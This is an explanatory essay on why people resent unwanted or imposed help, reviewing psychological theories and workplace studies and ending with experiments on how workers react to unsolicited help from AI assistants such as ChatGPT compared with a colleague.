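# Unwanted help and what it teaches about designing AI assistants

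## What unwanted help is and why people mind it

Unwanted help is help that the recipient would rather not have. For example, Nina is preparing slides for a client meeting on Monday. On Friday evening her colleague Tom opens the shared file, rewrites most of the slides, and messages her that he had an hour free and the deck is ready. Nina had not asked him to do this. He meant to help, and his slides may well be better than hers. She is still annoyed, spends part of the weekend restoring her version, and does not show Tom her next deck.

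Social psychologists have studied reactions like Nina's since the 1960s, almost always with human helpers, but the helper can now be a program. A proactive assistant is an AI system that offers help or acts without a prompt from the user, and common office tools already do this. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, give the examples of Gmail's Smart Compose, which fills in sentences as people type, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which suggests edits during meetings. Whether Nina would mind help from a program as much depends on what bothered her about Tom's, and psychologists have several competing explanations.

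### Asked for and wanted are different things

Whether someone asked for help and whether they wanted it are separate questions, and all four combinations occur. Saying "he helped without being asked" therefore doesn't fully describe Nina's trouble.

| | Nina wants the help | Nina does not want the help |
|---|---|---|
| **She asked** | A chart will not display properly, and she asks Tom to fix it. | Her manager expects everyone to run slides past Tom, so she asks him and hopes he is too busy. |
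| **She did not ask** | She is stuck on the chart and too embarrassed to ask. Tom notices and offers. | Tom rewrites the deck on Friday evening. |

Helpers can observe what a person asks for, but they have to infer what the person wants, and they often get it wrong. *Bereavement and mental health factors associated with seeking and receiving support* found that of 586 bereaved Canadian adults who had received support after their loss, 249 (42.5%) had not wanted it.

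Whether people want advice also seems to matter more than whether they ask for it. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes*, which combines a survey with a scenario study, found that people rated unsolicited advice as less useful than solicited advice, and were less likely to follow it, only when they had not been open to advice. Paik (2014), in *The Effects of Solicitation of Advice and Want for Advice*, surveyed 128 first-year graduate students about advice they had received. The students felt the least threat to their image as competent people when they had wanted the advice and got it without asking. Asking can itself threaten that image, and a helper who correctly guesses that someone wants advice spares them from having to ask.

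Unsolicited support is not always unwelcome, and some groups even seem to do better with it than with support they requested. *Did you really need to ask?* recounts work by Mojaverian and Kim in which Asian Americans reported less stress and higher self-esteem after unsolicited support than after support they had asked for, while European Americans showed no difference. In an exploratory analysis, *Social Support in Two Cultures* found that European Americans rated unrequested practical support as the least stressful kind.

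### Requested, offered and imposed help

Requested help, which many papers call reactive help, comes after the recipient asks for it. Unsolicited help, which papers also call anticipatory or proactive, comes without a request and can be either offered or imposed. If Tom had written on Friday, "Shall I have a go at the slides?", he would have been offering help, and Nina could have declined before anything happened to her file. Instead he imposed help, which means he gave her no chance to decline it first.

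Greenberg and Saxe (1975), in *Importance of Locus of Help Initiation and Type of Outcome*, distinguished between requested, offered and imposed help. They had 149 students imagine writing a history paper while a classmate had the key library book on loan. In one version, the student phones and asks to borrow it. In another, the classmate offers it. In the third, the student says there is no need, but the classmate brings it anyway.

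Nina can undo Tom's changes, but that is more work than declining an offer. She has to read the new slides, decide what to keep and explain herself to Tom on Monday. An offer leaves her a choice, but it also gives her a small social problem, because refusing can embarrass the person who offered. Floyd and Ray start from this observation in *Thanks, but no thanks*, for which they collected 503 people's accounts of support they had not wanted.

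### Five theories, and what each predicts for Nina

Equity theory holds that people feel uneasy when what they get out of a relationship is out of proportion to what they put in. Tom has given up an hour for Nina, who has given nothing in return. Under the norm of reciprocity, the widespread expectation that people return favours, she is now in his debt. *Feeling Gratitude and Depletion*, a paper on help between colleagues, treats this indebtedness as an unpleasant state in which a person feels both a strong desire and an obligation to repay. If the debt is what bothers Nina, her discomfort should depend little on the quality of the slides. It should grow with the time Tom spent and fade once she has done him a favour of similar size. It should be worst if Tom is someone she can never repay, such as a senior partner who needs nothing from her.

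Attribution theory is about how people explain events, and Nina is trying to explain why Tom thought she needed help. Explanations differ in whether the cause lies inside or outside the person, whether the person can control it, and whether it will last. *Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025) explains that people volunteer help more readily when they attribute someone's struggle to a cause the person cannot control, such as low ability. Recipients know this, even as children, and they infer the helper's opinion of them from the help. If Nina thinks Tom stepped in because the client had moved the meeting forward, the cause is external and temporary. If she thinks he doubts she can make slides, the cause is internal and lasting.

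She may also wonder what Tom wanted for himself. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Blaine Landis and Colin Fisher describe asking people why others had given them advice. Solicited advice needed little explanation because people had asked for it. When advice was unsolicited, people thought the adviser wanted to take control, show off, do some good, or even undermine their confidence, and they suspected self-serving motives more often than when they had asked. Attribution theory therefore predicts that a believable, harmless reason for the rewrite would remove most of the hurt, even with the file already changed.

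Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that one feels is being taken away. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in four steps. First, the person has a freedom that they know about and feel able to use. Nina, for example, takes it for granted that she decides what her slides argue and in what order. Second, something threatens or removes that freedom, as Tom's rewriting does. Third, the person feels arousal, which is stronger when the threat is more severe. Fourth, the person tries to get the freedom back. Nina may restore the old version, or she may relieve the feeling by thinking worse of Tom. The lost option also tends to become more attractive, so she may come to prefer a slide she was about to delete. On this theory, the harm came from Tom imposing his changes, and asking Nina on Friday evening would have done very little harm.

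The threat-to-self-esteem model, which Fisher, Nadler and Whitcher-Alagna published in 1982, holds that nearly all help both supports and threatens the recipient. It supports them by solving a problem and showing that somebody cares, but it also marks them as someone who could not manage. Which effect is stronger depends on the helper, the help and the recipient. People feel good, like the helper and accept more help when the support outweighs the threat. Otherwise, they feel worse about themselves, think less of the helper, turn down further help and work harder at managing alone. Current papers use the term "self-threat" for this feeling that an event casts doubt on one's competence or independence.

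Under the model, help from a colleague of Nina's own grade should hurt her more than help from a professional designer, because people most naturally compare themselves with equals. Fisher and Nadler found this pattern in *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient*. Help from a similar person lowered people's self-esteem and confidence in the situation, while help from a dissimilar person raised their self-esteem. The subject of the help should matter too. In *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations*, Nadler (2002) writes about groups of unequal status and expects the stronger group to accept help more readily on matters marginal to its identity, such as a car stuck in mud, than on central ones. Nadler also distinguishes giving people the tools to solve a problem from giving them the full solution, since a full solution implies that they had nothing to contribute. Tom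 gave Nina a full solution, which should hurt more if she is known in the office for her presentations.

Self-determination theory holds that motivation and well-being depend on meeting three basic psychological needs, which are autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with other people). A single act of help can serve one need while damaging another. The rewriting took decisions away from Nina and left her with little part in the result, so her autonomy and competence suffer. Her sense of connection might improve if she sees the hour on Friday evening as kindness. *Intrusive social support among Black and White individuals with type 2 diabetes* (Naqvi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports both effects from 32 interviews. Participants generally disliked family support that they felt inhibited their autonomy, but Black participants could find it more acceptable because they knew it came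 from love. The theory also predicts that Nina will enjoy making slides less.

The theory is so broad that almost any reaction of Nina's can be explained afterward as a gain in one need that outweighed a loss in another. Researchers can test it only by measuring the needs separately. Baker (2025) did this in *The Right Support*, with 1,163 students who read scenarios and 99 employees who answered surveys over five weeks. Whether the help disempowered people and what motives they saw behind it best predicted how well their needs were met.

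### Where the predictions part

All five theories can explain why Nina is annoyed, so her annoyance does not help choose between them. Their predictions differ when the case changes.

| What troubles Nina | Tom only offers, and she can decline | She can never repay Tom | A program rewrites the slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | Little harm; she owes almost nothing yet | Worse | Easier; nothing is owed |
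| What Tom must think of her | Still hurts, unless the reason is plain and harmless | No direct difference | Easier if it does this to everyone's slides, harder if it picked hers out |
| Lost freedom | Little harm | Worse only if she feels pressed to repay | Just as bad; her version is gone either way |
| Threatened self-esteem | Still hurts; the offer implies she needs it | Worse if his means mark him as her superior | Unclear; no equal has outdone her, but a machine has |
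| Unmet needs | Spares her autonomy, may still dent her competence | Worse if the relationship becomes lopsided | Worse in one respect; no human kindness offsets the loss |

The offer is the most useful of these variations because Tom leaves the file alone but still reveals that he thinks the slides need work. The evidence on offers leans slightly towards competence as the explanation. Harari and Amir found no significant difference in self-threat between an AI helper offering to act and acting. Greenberg and Saxe's students did not like the classmate who forced the book on them any less than the one who only offered it. *Unasked-for support and unsolicited advice* (1999) reported that 122 adults of different ages, presented with 35 situations of unsolicited support, found such support more unpleasant than pleasant, mainly because it implied incompetence.

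Paik's results from graduate students suggest the opposite. Paik measured the threat to the students' competent image separately from the threat to their freedom of action, and only the threat to freedom accounted for how helpful they judged the advice. Nobody has settled this, but both sets of results could be right if an implied judgement mostly affects how people feel about themselves and lost freedom mostly affects how they rate the help.

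On the competence account, asking for help should hurt too, because the person asking openly admits a lack, but it only sometimes does. In an earlier experiment by Broll and colleagues, which Greenberg and Saxe discuss, people working on a hard logic problem liked a consultant less when they had requested the help than when the consultant had offered it. Greenberg and Saxe's own students, however, liked the classmate best when they had asked. Greenberg and Saxe explain the difference by arguing that needing an expert's help with logic reflects on one's ability, while borrowing a book that someone else happens to have does not. Nina's slides are closer to the logic problem, which may be why she had not asked anyone.

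Debt explains resentment less well, at least on its own. In the library-book story, the students who had asked for help felt more obliged than those who had only received an offer, but they also liked the classmate more. In another experiment, Fisher and Nadler varied how well supplied the helper was. Help from someone with few resources is a greater sacrifice and should create a heavier debt, yet people who received it saw themselves more positively than people who got no help. Help from a well-supplied donor lowered recipients' view of themselves. These results fit a threat to self-esteem much better than they fit debt, although the experiment measured self-perception and not the feeling of owing.

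People may mind unwanted help because it puts them in a debt they didn't choose. Brehm and Cole reported in 1966 that people who received a favour when it mattered to them to be free of obligation became less willing to do anything in return. They interpreted this as reactance against a threat to the freedom not to owe. Schopler later explained the same result by attribution, arguing that such an unexpected favour seemed to be done for the giver's own reasons. El-Alayli (2000), in *Does It Pay to Be Nice?*, set out to test obligation and reactance against each other, along with the possibility that people simply distrust an unpredictable giver. These explanations overlap enough that it takes an experiment designed for the purpose to separate them.

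Replacing Tom with a program wouldn't isolate the effect of debt. The user would owe no one a favor, but might also worry less about being judged. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found across several studies that people feared negative evaluation less after receiving social support from an AI than from a human. If people minded help from software less, attribution and self-esteem could therefore explain it just as well as debt. Harari and Amir expect the lack of reciprocity to have the opposite effect. They argue that give and take makes asking a colleague for help feel normal, and that without it, help from an AI could be more threatening, even when the user has asked for it.

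Baker suggests that some help is simply bad, a possibility none of the five theories addresses. Researchers tend to attribute a poor reaction to injured self-esteem when the help may not have helped. If Tom's slides contain two wrong figures, those errors are enough to explain Nina's irritation.

### What different kinds of study can prove

To rule out Baker's explanation, a researcher has to hold the quality of the help constant, and some kinds of study do this better than others.

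In a vignette experiment, people read about a situation and report how they would react. The researcher writes several versions and assigns them to people at random. If the versions differ in only one respect, any difference in the answers larger than chance would produce must come from that respect. Greenberg and Saxe could make the borrowed book useful or useless by changing the text. The weakness is that participants have nothing at stake. They report what they imagine they would feel, which may be stronger or weaker than what they would actually feel, and they do not have to act on it. The versions can also differ in more ways than intended, as Harari and Amir acknowledge of their own.

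Laboratory experiments also assign treatments at random, but the task and the help are real. In the first of Sierksma and Brummelman's three experiments, 251 Dutch children aged seven to nine solved puzzles on a laptop. The computer told every child that three of six answers were right, regardless of how the child had done. It then said that a researcher had decided the child needed the correct answer, a hint, or no help. Across all three experiments, with 619 children, those who got help felt less competent and liked the task less, though the effects were modest. Because help was assigned at random, these effects can't be explained simply by weaker children getting more help. But the children who got help were also told they needed it ("the researcher decided you need…"), and the helper was a stranger they had known for about 20 minutes, whereas Nina and Tom have worked together for years.

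A survey can measure help between people with such a history, but it is the weakest of the three at proving causes. Struggling colleagues get more help, so help and feelings of incompetence would appear together in a survey even if help never harmed anyone. Following the same people over several weeks, as Baker did, shows which came first, which rules out some explanations but not all.

Even good experiments have a related weakness. Papers in this field often report that self-threat "mediates" an effect, meaning that unsolicited help raises self-threat, which in turn makes people less willing to accept help. Participants were randomly assigned a kind of help, so the first link is causal. But their level of self-threat was not randomly assigned, so the evidence for the second link is no stronger than a correlation in a survey. People who felt more threatened may have been less willing for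 some other reason, such as a general dislike of being interrupted.

To compare results across studies that use different scales, researchers often report the effect size d: the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread (the standard deviation) within the groups. One of Harari and Amir's comparisons is very close to Nina's case. Some participants imagined that a colleague offered, unasked, to help with a presentation, and their self-threat averaged 2.83 with a standard deviation of 1.46. Others imagined asking the colleague for that help, and averaged 1.83 with a standard deviation of 0.94. The typical spread is the square root of the average of the two squared deviations, about 1.23, so

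d = (2.83 − 1.83) / 1.23 ≈ 0.81.

If the answers in both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread of 1.23, a d of 0.81 would mean that the average person who got the unasked offer felt more threatened than about 79% of those who had asked. By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But a small d on one outcome can matter more than a large d on another. A loss of 0.2 in how well Nina later makes slides without Tom could well be more serious than a difference of 0.8 in imagined discomfort.

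## What imposed help does to people at work

The workplace experiment closest to Nina's case is *Receiving instrumental support at work* (Deelstra, Peeters and colleagues, 2003), which studied how 48 temporary administrative workers reacted when somebody imposed practical help on them. Based on the threat-to-self-esteem model, the researchers expected workers to react badly, but less so when they needed the help. Need depended on whether the worker could solve the problem alone. If she could, a colleague who steps in takes over a job she could have finished and implies that she couldn't have. She has less to lose by letting somebody else try a problem she can't solve.

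The researchers looked at how the workers felt about themselves, how they viewed the exchange with the helper, and how their bodies responded. Imposed help provoked negative reactions unless the problem was unsolvable, and even then its effect was neutral.

Gray, Spector and colleagues (2020) report in *Helping may be Harming* that after imposed help, heart rate rose and respiratory sinus arrhythmia fell. Respiratory sinus arrhythmia is the normal quickening and slowing of the heartbeat with each breath, which tends to shrink under stress. This evidence is useful because people can't easily exaggerate their heart rate to complain or play it down to be polite. However, heart rate also rises when somebody interrupts or starts a conversation, so the measurement shows arousal but not whether the workers felt belittled.

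On the threat-to-self-esteem model, help did no good even to people who were stuck because the relief of getting help and the sting of needing it cancelled out. But a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected in a sample of only forty-eight people. Temporary workers may also be unusually keen to look capable, since they have to win their next assignment. I would not conclude from this experiment alone that imposed help never does any good.

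### How recipients treat the helper

Nina did not show Tom her next deck. Harari, Parke and Marr (2022), in *When Helping Hurts Helpers*, looked for this kind of harm to the helper in four studies. They compared help that follows a request with help that comes before one, and the second category included both offers and completed help. Their results therefore apply to unsolicited help in general, not to imposed help in particular.

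*When Helping Hurts the Helpers and How to Avoid It* (Maryland Smith, 2021), an article from the University of Maryland's business school, describes four studies of unsolicited help at work. Two were experiments with a simulated workplace scenario. In a third experiment, workers recalled help from their own experience. The fourth was a field study of consultants at a multinational professional services firm. Recipients found unsolicited help more threatening than requested help and were less likely to accept it. They also rated the helper's performance lower and thought less of their relationship with the helper.

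Help from someone senior was the most threatening, help from peers could also threaten, and junior helpers were not penalized. This pattern can be reconciled with Fisher and Nadler's finding that help hurts more when it comes from someone similar, if people mind help from anyone whose ability or opinion affects their own standing. Nina's manager judges her work, while a professional designer neither judges it nor competes with her. According to Marr, employees may read an offer of help from the boss as a sign that they are doing something wrong.

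These findings are fairly convincing because they come from both scenario experiments, which can show cause, and consultants' judgments of their actual colleagues.

Some recipients may do more than give a poor rating. *Biting the Hand That Feeds*, a paper based on four studies, argues that people who see help as a threat to their status can come to envy the helper and then retaliate by undermining them, instead of feeling grateful and repaying the help.

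Helpers are also less likely to receive gratitude when nobody asked for their help. Lee, Bradburn and colleagues (2019) found this in *The Benefits of Receiving Gratitude for Helpers* by surveying employees every day and, in a second study, collecting accounts of particular incidents. Helpers who received gratitude felt that they had done more good and were more engaged in their work the next day.

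The daily study followed 54 full-time employees over 10 days and collected 232 daily observations, about four each, according to a Michigan State University press release. The release also claims that people who receive unrequested help begin to doubt their competence and feel a threat to their autonomy. But the measures it lists, which are daily helping, gratitude received, perceived social impact and work engagement, all cover the helper's side. The gratitude result is therefore no evidence that recipients felt worse. The release says Russell Johnson, one of the researchers, would study the recipients' point of view next.

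A lack of gratitude doesn't necessarily mean resentment. People who ask for help usually have a pressing problem, and asking more or less commits them to saying thank you. Johnson also says in the release that people who help without being asked often misunderstand the problem. Recipients may then thank them less because the help was less useful.

### Unwanted help and the evening after work

The studies so far concern how people react to an episode of help and to the person who gave it. In *When help is not wanted*, Schulz, Fay and colleagues (2024) asked whether the effects continue after work. They measured affective rumination, which is going over work problems in an upsetting way, and psychological detachment, the ability to put work out of one's mind. They proposed that unwanted help frustrates people's needs for autonomy and competence, which in turn increases rumination and reduces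 detachment.

The first survey covered 279 employees in Germany at a single point in time. Those who reported more unwanted help also reported more frustration of both needs. The more frustrated employees were, the more they ruminated and the less they detached. Hedrih (2024), in *Unwanted help is frustrating, study finds*, adds that the researchers asked whether colleagues had given the help rudely. Rudeness did not account for the link with frustration. This check is worthwhile because people who impose help may also be rude.

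In the second survey, 194 employees answered a questionnaire and 165 of them answered another two weeks later. Unwanted help was again associated with frustration of both needs, but only frustrated autonomy predicted later rumination and, through it, poorer detachment. If this is right, Nina lies awake more because Tom took over her slides than because she doubts she can make them. This fits Paik's finding that lost freedom mattered more than a threatened image when graduate students judged advice.

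The two-week lag separates only the later steps of the chain. The researchers related unwanted help to need frustration using answers from the same questionnaire, so someone who already felt controlled at work might have remembered more of her colleagues' help as unwanted. The researchers also did not record whether employees accepted the help, so someone who declined three offers could have the same score as someone whose colleague rewrote three reports.

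### Surveys of unhelpful support

Imposed help is one kind of "unhelpful workplace social support", which has a larger body of research. The term covers anything colleagues or supervisors do that the recipient considers well meant but useless or harmful. Gray and colleagues report that in 2010 Beehr, Bowling and Bennett linked three kinds of support to strain, including emotional exhaustion and physical symptoms: support people did not want, support that made them feel inadequate, and support that drew their attention to how stressful their situation was.

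To find out what else belonged on the list, Gray and colleagues asked people to describe a time when someone tried and failed to help them at work. Of 250 responses, 116 contained a usable incident. The researchers sorted these into 11 categories, which they turned into a questionnaire. The final version has 28 items in seven groups, and they gave it to 176 employees in various occupations and to 496 nurses in the United States.

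Every group of items correlated with every form of strain in both samples. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means two scores have no straight-line relationship. The correlations with two of the outcomes were as follows.

| What colleagues do | Confidence in one's competence: employees / nurses | Burnout: employees / nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise while helping | −.53 / −.30 | .32 / .38 |
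| Impose help | −.39 / −.16 | .38 / .30 |
| Give partial or vague help | −.48 / −.30 | .48 / .45 |
| Fail to follow through, or make mistakes | −.41 / −.18 | .47 / .46 |
| Help shortsightedly, for example by doing a task instead of showing how | −.48 / −.37 | .30 / .34 |
| Comfort badly | −.52 / −.30 | .45 / .47 |
| Give conflicting advice | −.42 / −.24 | .56 / .40 |

Imposed help had the weakest link to confidence in both samples. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one score that go along with differences in the other. That share is about 15% for the employees and under 3% for the nurses. The nurses were also an unusual group, since Gray and colleagues emailed about 100,000 addresses to get those 496 completed surveys, although many of the addresses were wrong or out of date. Nurses with strong feelings about their colleagues' help may have been more likely to reply.

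Among the 176 employees, though, imposed help had the highest average frequency of the seven. It seems that either people tolerate a good deal of it without losing much confidence, or less confident people mind it less.

Other researchers have since used the questionnaire. Paul Spector, a co-author of the original work, writes in *Unhelpful Help Is Detrimental Social Support* that Hughes and colleagues replicated that work and linked unhelpful help to further outcomes. *Why Your Help Is Unhelpful* (2024) proposes that such help lowers work engagement by frustrating people's needs and causing negative emotions. Its definition of unhelpful support includes both unwanted help and help that a colleague got wrong, so its overall score cannot separate Tom's overstepping from any mistakes he made.

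Ponsteen and Holm (2026), in *Whose helping hurts?*, had more trouble with the questionnaire. They asked 157 working adults, many of them found through personal networks and around a Swedish campus, to rate both coworkers and supervisors. They then ran a factor analysis, which checks whether answers to related questions rise and fall together, as they should if the questions measure the same thing. The imposed-help items did not group together, and Ponsteen and Holm left them out of their main tests. With nearly 60 items and only 157 people, this could be a statistical accident. Gray and colleagues had found that imposed-help items grouped together in one sample and confirmed it in another. Still, "imposed help" may cover different experiences. A manager who takes over a task and a coworker who volunteers tips both impose help, but employees who get a lot of one may not get much of the other.

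A 1999 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) by Viswesvaran, Sanchez and Fisher found that support at work goes with less strain, so the findings above don't mean that support is generally harmful. Another meta-analysis, by Mathieu, Eschleman and Cheng (2019), found many cases of "reverse buffering", in which stressful conditions go with more strain among people who get more support. Gray and colleagues suspected that unhelpful support might explain those cases, and tested this in 36 combinations of stressor, strain and sample. Two showed the expected pattern and twelve showed the opposite. They suggest that people under severe strain may have little room left to feel worse.

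### Does unwanted help cause the strain?

Because struggling employees get more help, even harmless help can look harmful in these surveys, and the distortion can be large.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 employees are struggling. Colleagues give uninvited help to 30 of them and to 10 of the 50 who are doing fine. Half of the struggling employees are exhausted, compared with a tenth of the others, and the help has no effect on anyone. Of the 40 people who got help, 16 are exhausted (15 who were struggling and one who was not), or 40%. Of the 60 who got none, 14 are exhausted (10 who were struggling and four who were not), or 23%. In a survey, people who got uninvited help would be much more likely to be exhausted, even though the help didn't cause their exhaustion.

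Strain can also change how people see help. After a bad week, Nina might experience an ordinary suggestion as interference. Gray and colleagues took account of people's mood while they filled in the survey, and unhelpful support still predicted every kind of strain. But a questionnaire about present mood won't capture months of exhaustion or a badly run workplace. Overall unhelpful support correlated with obstacles such as poor equipment and inadequate training, at .71 among the employees and .57 among the nurses. An employer that provides neither good equipment nor adequate training could easily produce both clumsy help and burnt-out staff.

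Following people over time can help show whether unwanted help causes harm, provided that researchers measure the help before the harm and account for how people felt beforehand. If they don't account for earlier feelings, help may appear to cause exhaustion when someone who was already exhausted reports more unwanted help in the first week and more exhaustion in the third. Researchers can also use repeated surveys to compare each person with herself, for example by checking whether Nina does worse than usual after a week with more unwanted help than usual. This rules out explanations based on stable differences between people, such as a gloomy temperament, but not a sudden deadline that brings both stress and helpful colleagues.

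A second problem, which better timing would not fix, is that some of the correlation between unwanted help and frustrated autonomy is built into the questions. Schulz and colleagues asked employees if anyone at work had tried to help them "regardless of whether you wanted it or not". An employee who says yes is reporting that people at work ignore her wishes, which is much the same as saying that her autonomy is frustrated. One of Gray and colleagues' items has the same problem: "Try to help by completing tasks for me that I want to do myself."

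Taken literally, the German question also covers help that the employee turned out to want, if the colleague hadn't checked first. It may therefore measure disregard as much as unwanted help. That would fit the result for autonomy well, but it would also mean that a considerate person who guessed wrong does less harm than the paper's title implies.

The overlap is much less of a problem for outcomes that do not resemble the question. The wording of an item does not raise anyone's heart rate, and sleeplessness or resignation would be better tests than another scale of frustration. Researchers can also ask separately how much help people want and how much they receive. In a two-week study of instrumental support and emotional exhaustion, 59 workers reported how much work-related help they desired, so that the researchers could compare it with the help they received. The design is based on the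 idea that people do best when the two amounts match. By that standard, a worker who wants two hours of help and gets none is badly served, as is one who wants none and gets two hours, but a scale of unwanted help can detect only the second worker's problem.

### Uninvited help or bad help?

Some of the harm blamed on the lack of a request may also come from the help being bad. In one of Gray and colleagues' incidents, a colleague helped a busy restaurant server by greeting one of the server's tables. The guests were secret shoppers, sent by the restaurant to assess its service. The colleague was out of uniform, did not introduce herself and suggested no drinks, and the server failed the assessment. The server would have had reason to be annoyed even if they had asked for the help.

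Help that people ask for often goes wrong too. Pillemer, a management researcher at New York University, describes a long study of a company she calls Glow, where helping was an official value. The research team conducted 69 interviews and analysed 401 diary entries about help. When recipients had sought help, they rated it unhelpful in a quarter of the episodes. Researchers who argue that help fails because nobody asked for it therefore have to show that uninvited help fails more often than this.

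Gray and colleagues classed only seven of their 116 incidents (6%) as imposed help. Nearly half concerned impractical help (28) or partial help (27). These counts don't establish that poor quality is a far more common grievance than intrusion, because the researchers had asked for a time when the support "was not actually helpful". People answering that question are more likely to recall incompetent helpers than competent ones who should have asked first. Nina might never think of Tom's slides, because they may have been better than hers.

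The survey results lean the same way. Gray and colleagues ran regressions that included all seven kinds of unhelpful support as predictors of each outcome, to estimate what imposed help adds among people who report equal amounts of the other six. Across six outcomes and two samples, imposed help was a statistically significant predictor in three of the twelve cases. Only one suggested harm: employees who reported more imposed help were less satisfied with their coworkers. In the other two, more imposed help went with less negative feeling among the employees and more confidence among the nurses.

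The nurses' results are poor evidence that imposing help builds confidence. The kinds of unhelpful support overlap heavily, and when predictors overlap, a regression can assign their shared effect to one and give another the wrong sign. Among the employees, imposed help correlated at .66 with shortsighted help, which includes doing someone's task instead of showing them how, as Tom did with Nina's slides. Holding shortsighted help constant may therefore remove part of what makes imposed help objectionable. For the nurses, shortsighted help was the strongest predictor of low confidence, which suggests that taking over the whole task matters more than helping without being asked.

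In the 2026 survey, employees who got more vague or incomplete help from their supervisors felt less valued at work. One standard deviation more of such help went with feeling 0.36 standard deviations less valued. Ponsteen and Holm found a slightly stronger link for subtly belittling help, such as help that comes with reproaches, which they measured on a separate scale. In the earlier surveys they review, the best predictors were critical, conflicting, partial and undependable support, depending on the outcome, and imposed help was not among them.

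Baker had students read scenarios that varied in whether the help was requested or unsolicited, whether it left the recipient more or less able to act, and whether the helper wanted to do good or to make an impression. Disempowerment and the helper's motives were the key predictors, and Baker does not list whether the help was requested among them. In the five-week survey of employees, the perceived quality of the help was important in predicting their well-being. Baker notes that research on helping rarely measures quality.

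The quality of the help probably accounts for much of the gap between welcome and unwelcome help in surveys. It is a weaker explanation for Harari and colleagues' experiments, where people could rate a helper lower for an offer before receiving any help. They may have expected poor help, which Baker notes is sometimes why people turn it down. But senior people usually know more, so the judgement implied by an offer is a better explanation than expected quality for why people reacted worst to offers from senior colleagues.

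### How certain the effects are

The firmest conclusion is that unsolicited help can, by itself, make people feel threatened and think less of the helper. Harari and colleagues found this in experiments and in the field, with an exception when the helper was junior. Deelstra and colleagues found negative reactions to imposed help in people doing administrative work, except when the problem was unsolvable. A rule against ever helping without being asked would go well beyond this evidence.

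Lasting harm is much less certain. Employees who report unwanted or unhelpful support also report more burnout, rumination and wishes to quit, but bad workplaces and struggling workers could produce the same pattern. Researchers have also mostly measured feelings, opinions and intentions, so we don't know whether Nina would make worse slides a month later, or better ones because she had studied Tom's. To find out, researchers would have to separately vary whether workers asked for help and how good the help was, in real work, and then check the workers' performance after the helper had gone.

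## Whether people react to an AI's unsolicited help as they do to a person's

The helpers in the workplace studies were people, so the results may not hold for software. Harari and Amir tested this by giving workers the same scenario with either a colleague or an AI as the helper. The workers found unsolicited help about equally threatening from both. But they also found the AI's help somewhat threatening when they had asked for it, so asking made less difference with the AI than with a colleague.

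### The same message from a colleague and from ChatGPT

Harari and Amir recruited 801 full-time workers in the United States and analysed the answers of the 761 who passed attention checks. Participants imagined that they were on a consulting team preparing a client presentation. The helper was either ChatGPT or Taylor, a colleague writing on Microsoft Teams. In the requested versions, participants asked the helper for ideas, and the helper replied that it would be happy to help. In the unsolicited versions, a message popped up as they worked, saying "Hey, let me help you with this" and telling them to upload their data.

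Participants then rated five statements, including that the helper "makes me question my competence", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The self-threat score is the average of the five ratings. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Helper | Requested | Unsolicited | Difference | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 1.83 (0.94) | 2.83 (1.46) | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 (1.22) | 2.70 (1.50) | 0.33 | 0.24 |

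For ChatGPT, the typical spread is about 1.37, so

d = (2.70 − 2.37) / 1.37 ≈ 0.24.

If the answers followed bell curves, the average person who got an unsolicited message from ChatGPT felt more threatened than about 59% of those who had asked ChatGPT for help, and with Taylor the figure was 79%.

The effect is about a third as large for the AI, mainly because its requested help was more threatening than Taylor's (d of about 0.50). The scores for unsolicited help, 2.83 for Taylor and 2.70 for ChatGPT, did not differ reliably. Waiting for a request therefore reduces the threat less when the helper is an AI. Measured from the bottom of the scale, which is 1, a request cut the threat from Taylor's help by more than half (from 1.83 points to 0.83) and from ChatGPT's by about a fifth (from 1.70 to 1.37).

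These averages are all below 4, the neutral point, so people on average disagreed that either helper threatened them, though less firmly when the help was unsolicited. Most were also willing to accept unsolicited help. On another seven-point scale, willingness to accept help from ChatGPT averaged 4.91 when it was unsolicited and 5.43 when it was requested. Unsolicited help from Taylor, a colleague, averaged 5.46, about the same as requested help from ChatGPT.

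Harari and Amir also asked participants whether they would recommend that their company keep using the technology. Those in the ChatGPT versions rated ChatGPT, but those in the Taylor versions rated Microsoft Teams, which Taylor had used to send the message. ChatGPT's lower score on this question is therefore not evidence that people prefer human helpers.

### An AI that offers and an AI that acts

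In the second experiment, 571 US workers imagined the same task with PPointAI, an assistant built into PowerPoint. One group asked it for help. Another got an offer that ended "Would you like me to proceed?" A third got a message that PPointAI had taken "the liberty" of generating ideas from their data, with a draft presentation attached.

Self-threat averaged 2.47 when people requested help, 2.93 when PPointAI offered it and 2.84 when PPointAI had already produced a draft. Compared with requested help, the effect size (d) was about 0.35 for the offer and 0.29 for the finished draft. The offer scored slightly higher than the draft, but the difference was not statistically significant. Harari and Amir had expected that an offer might be less threatening because it leaves people a choice.

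A result like this can mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to detect one. The t value is the difference divided by its standard error (the uncertainty in the estimate), so the reported t of 0.65 implies a standard error of about 0.09 / 0.65 ≈ 0.14. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so it runs from acting being 0.36 points less threatening than offering to 0.18 points more. The upper end is well below the 0.46 points by which an offer exceeded a request, so a big hidden effect is unlikely in this scenario.

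The bigger problem is the scenario. PPointAI attached a draft but changed nothing in the user's own file, and participants had no slides of their own to lose. PPointAI behaved less like Tom than like a colleague who emails an alternative version, which Nina could have ignored. The message offering help also required an upload before anything happened, while the other message came with a finished draft, whose value may have made up for some of the irritation at not being consulted.

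The result fits the competence explanation but hardly tests reactance. The self-threat questions cover competence, ability, status and anxiety, and someone could resent losing a choice without feeling less able. In a fair test, the program would overwrite real work, and researchers would ask people separately about their freedom to decide.

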